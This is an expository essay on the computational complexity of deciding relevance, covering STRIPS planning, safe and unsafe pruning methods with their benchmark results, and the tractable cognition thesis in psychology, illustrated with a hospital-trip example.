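| Ride the tram | at the stop, has a pass | at the clinic | at the stop |
| Buy a pass | has cash | has a pass | has cash |
| Withdraw cash | has a bank card | has cash | |
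| Buy flour | has cash | has flour | has cash |
| Bake a cake | at home, has flour | has a cake | has flour |

The shortest plan is to walk to the stop and ride the tram. A reader can easily see that the cake is irrelevant, but a planner has to compute this from the table.

### How hard planning is

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is a format for planning tasks that dates from 1971. With n facts there are $2^n$ possible states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. This is why planning seems harder than the NP-complete problems. A single setting of the other variables is enough to show that a variable is relevant in Kwisthout's sense, but a plan can be too long to write down.

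Planning needs little memory. To find out whether some plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every state as the halfway point and repeat the test on each half. Even when N is $2^n$, it has to halve only n times, so it never stores more than about n states at once, though it may take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by encoding computations as planning tasks. The facts record what is in each memory cell and what the machine is about to do, each action is one step of the machine, and the goal is that the machine accepts its input. A fast planner could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any computation that uses a modest amount of memory. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

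Planning becomes tractable if actions never make anything false and preconditions only require facts to be true. A planner can then take every available action until nothing new becomes true and check whether the goal is among the results. Finding the *shortest* plan is still NP-complete. Many planning heuristics ignore the facts that actions make false, because doing so makes the task much easier.

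### Two meanings of "irrelevant"

*Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation* (Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler, 1997) distinguishes two ways a fact or action can be irrelevant. It is completely irrelevant if it is part of no plan. It is solution-irrelevant if some plans include it but the planner can reach the goal without it.

These give very different answers for the hospital trip. No action in the table is completely irrelevant, because the woman could withdraw cash, buy flour and bake a cake before she leaves, and that would still be a plan. But she could do without any of the last four actions, so all four are solution-irrelevant.

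The second definition is closer to what people mean, but even a perfect test of single items would not yield a list of things that a planner could safely discard together. Suppose she could also take a bus. Then the tram and the bus are each solution-irrelevant because she could take the other, but she can't ignore both.

A perfect test is out of reach anyway, because Nebel and colleagues proved that deciding either kind of irrelevance is PSPACE-complete, just like planning.

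Deciding whether an action is relevant is no harder than deciding whether a plan exists, because a program that does the second can also do the first. To find out whether any plan includes baking a cake, the program gives "bake a cake" a new effect, "a cake has been baked", adds that fact to the goal and checks whether the modified task has a plan. To find out whether the goal can be reached without baking, it deletes the action from the original task and checks again.

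Deciding whether an action is irrelevant is also no easier than deciding whether a plan exists. Suppose we add one action, "finish", to any planning task. Its preconditions are the original goal, its only effect is the new fact "done", and "done" becomes the new goal. Every plan for the new task must then reach the original goal and use "finish". If the original task has a plan, "finish" is part of a plan for the new task and cannot be left out. If the original task has no plan, "finish" is part of no plan, and deleting it changes nothing. A quick test for either kind of irrelevance, applied to "finish", would therefore quickly reveal whether any given task has a plan. Kwisthout's formula "ψ AND x" uses the same trick, since x matters only if ψ can be satisfied.

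So discarding exactly the irrelevant parts of a task before planning requires solving a problem as hard as planning.

### The discarded rocket

Nebel and colleagues had a practical reason to care about relevance. Graphplan, the most efficient planner of the time, worked forward from the start and tried everything possible. In their block-stacking tests, it could handle at most about 15 blocks in an hour, including blocks irrelevant to the goal.

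Their remedy was a heuristic that looks for the smallest set of starting facts from which the goal seems reachable. It works backward from the goal and ignores whatever actions make false. They illustrate it with a task in which a, b and c are true at the start and the goal is x and y:

- O1 needs a and b. It makes x and z true and a false.
- O2 needs b and c. It makes x true.
- O3 needs c. It makes y true and c false.

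The goals are the facts x and y. Either O1, which requires {a, b}, or O2, which requires {b, c}, can produce x. Only O3, which requires {c}, can produce y. Two combined sets are therefore enough to produce both goals, {a, b, c} and {b, c}. The heuristic chooses the smaller set, {b, c}, and discards a. The planner can still reach both goals, provided it applies O2 before O3, because O3 uses up c.

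Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, even though the method ignores so much. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to choose the fewest people such that every committee on a list includes at least one of them. Each committee becomes a goal and each person a starting fact, and for each member of a committee, an action leads from that person's fact to the committee's goal. The smallest sufficient set of starting facts then corresponds to the smallest choice of people. Nebel and colleagues therefore used an approximation that keeps only the ten smallest sets found at each point.

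A small change to the example shows how the heuristic can fail. Suppose O2 also uses up c. The heuristic still discards a, because it ignores what actions make false. But O2 and O3 both need c, and now only one of them can use it. The task is easy to solve with a, since O1 produces x and O3 produces y, but it has no solution once a is discarded.

This is roughly what happened when Nebel and colleagues ran the heuristic on a standard set of tasks in which rockets carry cargo. It removed one of the rockets, which made the task unsolvable. The remedy was to keep every fact that appeared in any of the smallest sets. On two larger rocket tasks, this preserved a solution but saved no time. Graphplan took 107 seconds on the first without the heuristic and 108 with it. Keeping only a single smallest set happened to work on that task and cut the time to 0.4 seconds. Another version of the heuristic,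 which also discarded actions, made the same task unsolvable.

When the heuristic worked, it could make planning much faster. On a navigation task called Manhattan world, Graphplan ran out of memory after 24 hours. The heuristic took 14 seconds to shrink the task, and Graphplan then found a plan in 12 seconds. Nebel and colleagues suggested running Graphplan on the original task whenever the pruned one had no solution, which reduces the risk of pruning but can waste time.

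Planners soon became fast enough that the heuristic often took more time than it could save. In *RIFO Revisited*, Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) found that on most of their test tasks, the heuristic took longer to run than a newer planner, FF, took to solve the whole task.

Planning researchers still take the same risk, now with language models. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, asked GPT-5 to delete the irrelevant objects and actions from 175 large planning tasks. In one family of shopping and transport tasks, this cut the average number of actions from 385,000 to 17,000 and the average solving time from 696 seconds to 28. But across all 175 tasks, the planner solved 139 with pruning and 161 without it. Ten tasks were solved only with pruning, so the planner must have failed on 32 that it solved without pruning.

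A failure after this kind of pruning is also hard to interpret. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (Du, Zhan et al., 2026) trains a neural network to score how important each object is to a robot's task, and the planner starts with only the highest-scoring ones. If the planner runs out of time, it may be missing a crucial object or have too many useless ones, and these problems need opposite remedies. The system tries several remedies in parallel: it adds objects that seem to be missing, rebuilds the set from scratch, or goes back to a smaller set. On mazes full of movable obstacles, the full method failed 80% less often than its predecessor and planned in less than half the time, but it still can't guarantee that the objects it leaves out are irrelevant.

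### Safe pruning

Safe pruning does come with a guarantee. The basic method works backward from the goal and marks everything that could contribute to it:

1. Mark the facts in the goal.
2. Mark every action that makes a marked fact true.
3. Mark the preconditions of those actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark, then delete the unmarked actions.

For the hospital trip, the goal is "at the clinic", so the method first marks "ride the tram" and its preconditions, being at the stop and having a pass. It then marks "walk to the stop" and "buy a pass", which require her to be at home and to have cash. To supply the cash, it marks "withdraw cash", which requires a bank card. No action produces a bank card, so the marking stops. "Buy flour" and "bake a cake" remain unmarked, so the planner can leave them out of its search.

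In a plan without wasted steps, the last action must produce part of the goal, and each earlier action must produce either part of the goal or something a later action needs. Working backward from the goal, the method marks every action in such a plan, so deleting the unmarked actions leaves the plan intact. The marking is also fast, because each round either marks something new or ends the process, so there can't be more rounds than there are facts and actions.

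The guarantee covers only what is in the task description, which limits the planner's scope. Nobody included the price of copper in the table, so marking cannot reveal that it matters.

The method also keeps irrelevant actions, such as buying a pass or withdrawing cash when the woman already has a pass. In *Safe, Strong and Tractable Relevance Analysis for Planning*, Haslum, Helmert and Jonsson (2013) want a method to be safe, strong (it finds most of what is irrelevant) and efficient, but note that these aims conflict. Basic backward marking is safe and efficient, but on most tasks it is too weak to make much difference.

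They started from a stronger method that Ulrich Scholz proposed in 2004. It compares the routes by which something can change from one value to another. For example, the woman could get from the stop to the clinic directly, or she could go through a bakery that lets people through only if they buy something. Backward marking keeps the bakery route because it leads to the clinic. Scholz's method discards it because the direct route gets her to the same place, needs nothing extra and takes no more steps.

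There can be too many routes to compare one by one. If something has 20 possible values and can change directly from any of them to any other, there are about 17 quadrillion routes between any two. Haslum and colleagues therefore group routes and keep track of the least and the most that a route in each group might require. They discard a group only if its least demanding requirements are at least as strict as another group's most demanding ones. When the comparison is unclear, they keep both groups, so the method remains safe. It runs in polynomial time.

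They tested the approximate version of Scholz's method in four families of tasks, with a planner that searched for the best plan. In three of the four, it removed more than half of the actions from most tasks. With this pruning, the planner solved 9.9% more tasks and took 64% less time on those it could already solve, including the time for pruning. The exact version timed out on 54% of the tasks and did not let the planner solve any that the approximate version had missed, so a perfect test would have helped very little here.

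This method works best when each action changes only one thing, and Haslum and colleagues had to adapt three of their four families to fit. Other work improves the backward marking itself.

### Pruning the world model of a general agent

Planning researchers traditionally write task descriptions that contain little beyond what the task requires. An agent that has to handle many tasks needs a broader one. In *Task Scoping*, Kumar, Fishman and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent in the game Minecraft, whose world model must cover weapons, shelter and food even when its current goal is to make a bed. On one Minecraft task, a planner took over 57 minutes to find the best plan with the full model, and about three and a half minutes after the researchers deleted the irrelevant parts.

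What is irrelevant can depend on the starting situation. In another of their examples, an agent in a playroom wants to frighten a monkey, which it can do only while music is playing. To turn the music on, it has to press a button, and it needs the lights on to do that. But if the music is already playing and nothing in the plan will turn it off, the lights are irrelevant.

*Simplifying Planning Tasks with Fact-Level Relevance Analysis* (Allen, de Mello Koch et al., 2026) turns this idea into a series of refinements to backward marking.

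Their first refinement is to mark facts instead of variables. Fast Downward, the planning system that most modern planners build on, marks whole variables, such as whether the woman has cash, and keeps every action that changes them. It would keep "buy flour", because that uses up her cash. Allen and colleagues mark only the value that some action needs, in this case that she *has* cash. Buying flour doesn't give her cash, so marking that fact is no reason to keep the action.

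The second refinement deals with facts that are true from the start, like the music. If no marked action can make such a fact false, the method doesn't need to look for ways to make it true. The woman has a pass and riding the tram doesn't use it up, so the method drops "buy a pass" and "withdraw cash". Only walking to the stop and riding the tram remain, which is exactly the plan. If she had a single-use ticket instead, riding the tram would use it up, so the method would keep all the ways of getting another one. One ticket is enough for her trip, but the method doesn't count rides.

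The third refinement merges actions that have the same cost and the same relevant effects. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent can feed its tribe by gathering food, which it can do only when hungry, or by hunting, which has no preconditions. Since the agent can hunt instead of gathering, being hungry is irrelevant, and so is waiting to become hungry. The refinement therefore removes a valid plan, to wait and then gather, but keeps the better plan, to hunt.

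Finally, the method can work forward from the start, delete actions that have become impossible, and mark backward again, repeating both passes until nothing changes. In a toy task with ten actions, these steps together leave a single action, which is the best plan.

Allen and colleagues proved that none of these steps removes a shortest optimal plan, meaning one with the fewest actions among the lowest-cost plans. The steps also don't introduce plans that would fail in the original task.

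### What pruning gained

On tasks from 65 domains of the International Planning Competition, the gains were modest. Fast Downward's own pruning left 16.7 million actions in total. Marking facts instead of variables removed another 3.3%, and the planner solved 990 tasks within 30 minutes each, up from 982. All the refinements together removed 4.1%, but the planner then solved only 986 tasks, probably because the analysis took longer. In the 20 domains where marking facts made a difference, pruning took 532 seconds in total with that refinement alone and 5,069 seconds with all of them.

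Most competition tasks contain little that is irrelevant, so they are a poor test of how an agent with a broad world model would fare. Allen and colleagues therefore designed 80 Minecraft-like tasks, ten at each of eight sizes, where size is the number of agents. They chose these tasks to show the method at its best, so the results are weak evidence of how much irrelevance a typical task contains. The next table compares Fast Downward with the version that uses the first three refinements, at seven of the eight sizes. Each task had a five-minute limit.

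| Size | Actions kept, Fast Downward | Actions kept, new method | Solved, Fast Downward | Solved, new method | Seconds, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 67 | 12 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 587 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4,177 | 60 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 13,764 | 90 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 32,349 | 120 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 44.14 |
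| 25 | 62,938 | 150 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | none solved |

At size 20, pruning took about a fifth of a second and made ten otherwise intractable tasks solvable. Deciding relevance perfectly is as hard as planning, but here an imperfect, safe method removed more than 99% of the actions.

At size 25, the method pruned just as well, cutting 62,938 actions to 150, but the planner still solved none of the tasks. The number of remaining actions grows in proportion to the number of agents, with six for each, but the search time grows much faster. From size 15 to size 20, the number of remaining actions grew by a third and the search time by a factor of 45. At that rate, size 25 would take about half an hour and size 30 about a day.

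The cause is the number of states. After pruning, the tasks of size 20 still have 23 two-valued variables, which allow up to about 8 million states. Those of size 25 still have 28, which allow up to about 270 million. Every five additional agents multiply this maximum by 32.

### When everything is relevant

A planner can struggle even with excellent guidance and nothing to prune. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2007) studies planners that look for the best plan by estimating how many steps remain from each state. It assumes the estimates are wrong by at most a small constant, which makes them far better than any real planner's.

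In one example, a robot with two arms has to carry every ball from one room to another, so every ball is relevant. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps, and there are about 10 million possible states. Even if its estimates of the remaining steps are never off by more than one, a standard search may have to examine 5,046,269 states, about half of the total. The balls can go in any order, so almost half of the states lie on some shortest plan, and a planner whose estimates are slightly too low has to check them all before it can be sure that no shorter plan exists. The number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of balls.

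Finding a way to carry the balls is easy, and planners that accept any working plan solve the whole standard set of these tasks in a few milliseconds. The hard part is proving that no plan is shorter. Allen and colleagues also had their planner search for optimal plans, so one that accepted any working plan might well have solved their tasks of size 25. But accepting any plan does not help with every task, because Bylander's proof is about whether a plan exists at all.

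## The tractable cognition thesis

Deciding exactly what matters to a plan is as hard as planning itself, yet the woman with the hospital appointment quickly works out how to get there. Her mind may compute an easier function instead of solving the general problem. That function would give the right answer for trips across town but might give a wrong answer, or none, for the formulas that complexity theorists construct.

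The tractable cognition thesis extends this idea to everything the mind does. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) states that "human cognitive capacities are constrained by computational tractability." A capacity is something people can do, such as recognizing a face or understanding a sentence. A theory of a capacity specifies a function that gives an output for each input. If the thesis is right, such a theory can be correct only if its function is tractable. The premise that finding the relevant beliefs takes infeasible computation could then be true only of the function that philosophers described, not of the one that people compute.

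### Minimal rationality

Philosophers have often imagined a rational person as someone who draws every useful conclusion from her beliefs and never holds inconsistent ones. Nobody could meet this standard, since checking a set of beliefs for consistency is the satisfiability problem. In *Minimal Rationality*, Christopher Cherniak (1981) proposed a lower one, under which a rational agent makes some, but not necessarily all, of the useful inferences and removes some of the inconsistencies. She must make some inferences because we predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires, and we couldn't do so for a creature that never acted on its beliefs.

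Saying that a person makes some inferences leaves open which ones. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, used the psychology of memory to answer this. A person can think about only half a dozen or so items at once, and two beliefs can yield a conclusion only if both are among them. Everything else is in long-term memory, organized into something like files, and a search opens only a few of them.

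Cherniak's example is a man who holds a lit match over a gas tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that the match is lit and that flames ignite gasoline. But he is looking for light, so he searches his memory under sources of light and finds the match, without recalling the fact about gasoline, which is filed under starting fires. Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They seem to have filed the mold as a laboratory nuisance and the meaning of clear spots under theory, and they didn't consider that molds might release something that stops bacteria.

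This is a good but incomplete theory of how people determine what is relevant. Opening one file is quick however much a person knows, and the theory predicts which connections people will miss. But it explains the failures better than the successes. The woman who connects the copper price with the number 14 tram has crossed from one file to another, and the files alone don't explain how she knew where to look.

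Minimal rationality also doesn't specify an exact function. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, approve of Cherniak's decision to change the description of what people do when the old one proved intractable. But they point out that "some, but not necessarily all" is only a partial description, and that a weaker requirement can be just as intractable as the original. Showing that the revision helps requires stating the new function and proving that it is easier to compute.

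### Polynomial time, or a small parameter

The strict version of the thesis is that all cognitive functions can be computed in polynomial time. Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, calls it the P-Cognition thesis and credits Marcello Frixione with explicitly arguing for it in 2001. Psychologists have drawn different conclusions from it. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that, because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard, psychologists should give up logic-based theories of everyday reasoning. Van Rooij thinks this goes too far. She would keep the framework and narrow the function, because one intractable function can't discredit a whole framework, and the probabilistic framework that Oaksford and Chater prefer is full of intractable functions too.

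She also thinks that the strict version excludes too much. A problem can take exponential time in general and still be quick whenever some feature of the input is small. Let n be the size of the input and k the size of that feature, the parameter. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(k) \times n^c,$$

where c is a constant and f can grow as fast as it likes, but depends only on k. Van Rooij's own version, the FPT-Cognition thesis, is that cognitive functions are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice.

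For example, suppose the tram company wants to stop the cable thefts. It has 1,000 junctions and 10 guards, and it wants every stretch of cable to have a guard at at least one end. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 junctions out of 1,000, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than eight million years.

A much faster method is to pick any unguarded stretch of cable and try placing a guard at each end in turn, since at least one end must have a guard. Each choice uses up one of the ten guards, so there are at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of choices to follow. Following one takes roughly one pass through the network, so the whole search takes about $2^{10} \times 1{,}000$ steps, or roughly a million.

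Now suppose the company only needs every *junction* to have a guard or be next to a junction that does. This is the dominating set problem, and the trick works less well here because an unguarded junction with 300 neighbors can be covered by a guard in any of 301 places. Complexity theorists believe that no algorithm solves this problem in time $f(k) \times n^c$, where k is the number of guards.

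Van Rooij compares the two kinds of growth for a machine that takes 10,000 steps a second, using $n^k$ as a rough count of the sets to try:

| n | k | Time for $2^k \times n$ steps | Time for $n^k$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 seconds | 320 million years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 minutes | $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ years |
| 100 | 20 | 2.9 hours | $3.2 \times 10^{28}$ years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 29 hours | $3.2 \times 10^{48}$ years |

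The harder problem can become tractable under a different parameter. If no junction has more than four neighbors, as is likely in a real tram network, there are at most five places to try each time, and the search covers at most $5^{10}$ combinations, or about ten million. So it makes little sense to call a problem fixed-parameter tractable without naming the parameter.

The guard example also shows how fixed-parameter tractability relates to pruning. Any junction where more than ten stretches of cable meet must have a guard, because otherwise all of its neighbors would need one, and the company has only ten. The company can place those guards first and then drop every junction that has no unguarded cable left. If more than 110 junctions remain, ten guards can't be enough. This safe pruning therefore quickly shrinks a network of any size to at most 110 junctions or shows that the answer is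 "no". Van Rooij notes that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when some polynomial-time method can shrink every input to a size that depends only on k.

### Parameters for relevance

A suitable parameter makes relevance itself easy to determine. Take a formula with 1,000 variables in a row, where each condition joins only variables that lie within ten consecutive places. To test whether it is satisfiable:

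1. List the 1,024 settings of the first ten variables and cross out those that break a condition.
2. Move the window one place along the row. Keep a setting of the new window if it breaks no condition and agrees with some surviving setting of the old window on the nine variables they share.
3. Repeat until the end of the row. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some setting survives.

This again takes on the order of $2^{10} \times 1{,}000$ steps. The procedure also works if the row branches like a tree, and the treewidth measures how wide the window has to be. To check whether a variable x is relevant, one runs the same procedure on two copies of the formula at once, one with x true and one with x false, and looks for a setting of the other variables that satisfies only one copy.

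Suppose instead that nobody knows how the variables interact, only that 10 of the 1,000 matter. Finding those 10 by trial means checking up to $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ candidate sets, the same number as before. Most people would say that only a few things matter on a trip to the hospital, but knowing this seems nearly useless for guiding a search compared with knowing which things interact with which.

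That comparison is a little unfair, because someone who can experiment has a shortcut. If only ten variables matter, each of them makes a difference in at least one in $2^9 = 512$ settings. Flipping each variable in about 2,700 random settings would therefore find all ten with 95% probability, after some five million evaluations of the formula. But this requires being able to try any setting, and the woman can't rerun last Tuesday with cheap copper and everything else unchanged. If she has only her memories of past trips, ten variables can jointly determine whether she is late without any one of them being correlated with lateness. For instance, if she is late exactly when an odd number of them are true, and each is independently as likely to be true as false, then knowing nine of them wouldn't help her predict whether she'll be late.

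Van Rooij applies the same kind of analysis to theories in psychology. In Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, which he has applied to jurors, a person accepts or rejects each of a set of propositions. Some pairs belong together, so she should accept both or reject both, while others conflict, so she should accept only one. Satisfying as many of these constraints as possible is NP-hard. Van Rooij found an algorithm that takes on the order of $2^k \times n^3$ steps for n propositions with k conflicts. For 30 propositions, that is about 7 million steps with 8 conflicts and about $3 \times 10^{16}$ with 40. Psychologists can test whether jurors rely on there being few conflicts, because if they do, they should do worse as conflicts multiply, even when the number of propositions stays the same.

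In vision research, the choice of parameter settled a dispute. John Tsotsos had argued that finding a target in an image, without hints about where or what to look for, takes time exponential in the number of pixels. Paul Kube replied with an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the highest brightness value times the square of the number of pixels. For 10,000 pixels and 256 brightness levels, that is about 26 billion steps, compared with $2^{10{,}000}$.

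The weak point of the fixed-parameter version is its requirement that parameters be small. Every solvable problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input, so the thesis would exclude no solvable problem if any parameter counted. Van Rooij grants that her version is less formal for this reason and leaves it to psychologists to find out which parameters are small. The evidence so far is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which the polynomial-time version fails and the fixed-parameter version holds, but also one in social reasoning where the computational difficulty doesn't match what people find difficult.

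### Does the worst case matter for minds?

Van Rooij gives two replies to the objection that people don't meet the worst case. If the hardest inputs never occur, people are solving a restricted problem, and psychologists should specify that problem. If such inputs do occur, the average time often grows as fast as the worst-case time. Finding one number in a list of n takes n looks at worst and about n/2 on average, and finding one particular subset of n items takes $2^n$ tries at worst and half that on average.

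Those examples are too convenient, because both are blind searches, where the only method is to check the possibilities. Satisfiability is a fairer test, and practical solvers handle it so well that one has to search for inputs that defeat them. The reply about restricted problems is correct, but psychologists still have the hard task of describing the inputs that people actually meet.

The brain's parallelism does little to make exhaustive search tractable. Even if each of its roughly 86 billion neurons were a separate computer, the search could run only about $2^{36}$ times as fast, enough to handle 36 more true-or-false variables in the same time.

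A more promising objection is that many problems are small. Someone weighing 20 yes-or-no considerations faces about a million combinations, and van Rooij agrees that intractability is no issue at that size. This doesn't help much with deciding what is relevant, because the woman's problem is small only once she has her five facts, and she has to find those among everything she knows.

Chater and Oaksford have argued that the issue is misconceived. Just as a bird flies without doing any aerodynamics, people may behave *as if* they calculated the rational thing to do, thanks to evolution or long learning. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that intractability belongs to the function, so it doesn't matter whether the process is conscious or looks like calculation. If a physical system produces the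 right output for every input in reasonable time, then the function is tractable. Evolution could help only by storing the answers in advance, and there are far too many possible questions for that. A table with one entry for each set of 20 beliefs out of 1,000 would need about $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ entries.

They do accept one sense of "as if". People may compute a tractable function that agrees with the intractable one on the inputs of normal life and departs from it elsewhere, just as a bird flies well in ordinary air and badly in a violent storm. Such a mind doesn't have to check that its problems are easy as long as it stays in normal conditions, but it may get no warning when it leaves them.

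Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt think polynomial time is already too generous a limit, and find anything that takes more than $n^2$ steps implausible for a mind. Van Rooij answers that an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in a small parameter can take fewer steps than that. For example, with k = 10, $2^k + n$ is smaller than $n^2$ as soon as n reaches 33. This is a fair defense of her own version of the thesis, but Martignon and Schmitt have a point about the polynomial-time version, since "polynomial" is at best a rough stand-in for "fast enough for people".

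### A heuristic computes a different function

Many psychologists who learn that their theory is intractable keep it and add that people use a heuristic. For example, a psychologist might claim that people can tell whether a variable is relevant in Kwisthout's sense, meaning that it makes a difference in at least one possible situation. If a colleague objects that deciding this is NP-complete, the psychologist might reply that people imagine thirty situations and check whether the variable makes a difference in any of them.

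Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this kind of reply can't work. Let f be the function in the theory, H the heuristic, and $f_H$ the function that H computes. Since H is only a heuristic for f, f and $f_H$ differ on some inputs. One such input is a variable that matters in a single situation out of $2^{100}$. Its value under f is "relevant", but someone who imagines thirty situations will almost certainly answer "irrelevant". The psychologist has two theories that make opposite predictions about the same person, so any answer will count against one of them. H also can't explain how people compute f on such an input, because anyone who uses H doesn't compute f there.

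The psychologist can make the theory consistent again, and tractable, by replacing $f$ with $f_H$. The claim is then that people can tell whether a variable *often* makes a difference, which they can do quite well by imagining thirty situations. But this gives up the claim that people can solve the original problem, and the psychologist now has to find out whether they actually make this easier judgment.

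### What the three lemmas exclude

Defenders of heuristics can answer that f and $f_H$ may be too similar for the difference to matter. Van Rooij and colleagues consider three precise definitions of this similarity and prove that none can be met for NP-hard functions, assuming that P ≠ NP. In each case, such a heuristic could be converted into a fast exact algorithm, which contradicts that assumption.

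Suppose a polynomial-time heuristic gave wrong answers on only finitely many inputs. One could store these inputs in a table with their correct answers, check the table for each new input, and run the heuristic only if the input isn't there. The table never grows, so the lookup takes a fixed amount of time, and the combination is a tractable exact algorithm. No such algorithm exists, so the heuristic must err on infinitely many inputs.

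The exceptions may still be extremely rare. There are about $10^{301}$ inputs of 1,000 bits, and a heuristic that got $10^{200}$ of them wrong would fail less than once in $10^{100}$ tries on inputs chosen at random. For satisfiability, complexity theorists have proved the stronger result that the number of errors on inputs of length n can't stay below any fixed power of n, but the error rate could still approach zero as n grows. The lemma refutes the claim that a heuristic has only a few exceptions, but it doesn't show that anyone will ever run into one.

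**Closeness to the correct output.** Suppose a heuristic for satisfiability always got at most two variables wrong whenever a correct setting exists. With 100 variables, 100 settings differ from its output in one place and 4,950 differ in two. Including the output itself, that makes 5,051 settings to check, and one of them must be correct if any setting is, so the heuristic plus this check would solve satisfiability. The same argument works for any fixed number of wrong variables. It also works for other problems, such as Thagard's coherence problem, in which one can quickly list the neighbors of an output and recognize the correct one among them.

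The lemma applies only if the number of variables the heuristic could get wrong is fixed, so it doesn't apply to a heuristic that gets 90% of the variables right. If the heuristic could be wrong about a tenth of 100 variables, there would be about 19 trillion settings to check, and that number would grow exponentially as variables were added.

People might have a finite set of fast heuristics such that, for every input, at least one of them is right. Running them all is fast, but no fast method can pick the right output every time. If one existed, running the heuristics and then picking would be a tractable exact algorithm for an intractable problem.

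The simplest such set has two members, "always say yes" and "always say no". For every formula, one of them correctly answers whether it is satisfiable, and both are instant, so all the difficulty is in choosing between them. Anyone who explains human reasoning by a collection of simple methods must therefore also explain how people choose among them. That explanation can allow for mistakes, since the lemma covers only methods of choosing that never fail.

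### "Good enough" can be as hard as perfect

It is tempting to think that intractability comes from perfectionism. Van Rooij and colleagues credit both Cherniak and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer with suggesting this, and test it with variants of satisfiability (SAT):

| Problem | What it asks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | whether some setting meets all the conditions | NP-hard |
| Guess-SAT | an answer to SAT that is right more than half the time | believed intractable |
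| Good-enough-SAT | a setting that meets some chosen number of conditions | NP-hard |
| 2-SAT | the same as SAT, if no condition joins more than two statements | tractable |

In 2-SAT the answer must meet every condition, but it is still easy to find. The condition "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. Following these implications from statement to statement shows whether any statement both implies its own opposite and is implied by it, in which case no answer exists. As with the narrow window earlier, the problem is tractable because the input is restricted, here to two-statement conditions. Even with this restriction, lowering the standard for an answer doesn't always make a problem tractable, because finding the setting that meets the *most* two-statement conditions is NP-hard.

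Guess-SAT needs a more careful definition, because it is easy if "more than half the time" means by any margin. An algorithm can pick a random setting, answer "yes" if it meets all the conditions, and otherwise toss a coin weighted very slightly toward "no". With the right weighting, this is correct more than half the time on every formula, but with 100 variables the advantage over a fair coin can be as small as $2 \times 10^{-31}$. The problem becomes hard when the margin is fixed. An algorithm that was right 51% of the time on every formula could be run 23,000 times, and the majority answer would be right at least 99% of the time.

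The phrase "on every formula" also matters here. Being right about 51% of the formulas one encounters is a different task, and possibly a trivial one, since always answering "yes" is enough if most of them are satisfiable. People who say that a mind only has to beat guessing probably mean something closer to this task, and the hardness of guess-SAT has no bearing on how hard it is.

Good-enough-SAT is NP-hard because the required number of conditions can be set as high as all of them. A modest number, such as half, is easy to meet. If a setting fails a condition, the opposite setting, with every true and false swapped, meets it, so at least one of the two meets at least half of the conditions.

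One can do better if each condition joins exactly three different statements or their negations with "or". Such a condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of truth values its statements can take, so a random setting meets 7/8 of the conditions on average, or 875 out of 1,000. An algorithm can guarantee at least 875 by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of conditions met if the rest were set at random. That expected number starts at 875 and never falls. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed share above 7/8, such as 88%, is NP-hard, and therefore intractable, even for formulas in which some setting meets every condition.

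This is a gap in the case against approximation, because the lemma about closeness concerns how much an output resembles the correct one, and a setting that meets 7/8 of the conditions may look nothing like a setting that meets them all. The same gap exists for Thagard's coherence problem. The lemma applies to that problem too, but a method published by Michel Goemans and David Williamson in 1995 guarantees at least 87.8% of the best achievable coherence. In their later paper, van Rooij and colleagues distinguish closeness in value from closeness in structure and from a high probability of being exactly right. They accept that some intractable functions can be approximated in one of these senses, but consider them exceptions, and they want anyone who appeals to approximation to prove that it works for the function in question.

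Even for closeness in value, a fast method can only guarantee an error proportional to the best value, not a fixed one. If a fast method always came within five conditions of the best possible number, one could make six copies of the formula, each with its own variables, and run the method on all six as one big formula. It would lose at most five conditions in total, so it would have to do perfectly on at least one copy, which one could find by counting the conditions met in each. The method would then solve the original problem exactly.

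A proportional guarantee is useful when partial success counts, as when a delivery route is 10% longer than the shortest one, but it is of little use when every condition is essential. When the thieves have taken the tram cable, for example, taking a cab would meet four of the woman's five conditions but fail the fifth, because she can't afford the fare.

### Psychologists and engineers

The argument against heuristics seems to prove too much, since it would also imply that a pocket calculator does not divide. A calculator that divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3 may show 0.99999999, so strictly speaking it computes a different function from division. Yet it would be perverse to deny that it divides, and nobody could explain why its makers built it that way without mentioning division. Similarly, one might say that the purpose of people's heuristics for relevance is to compute f,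 even though they fall short of it.

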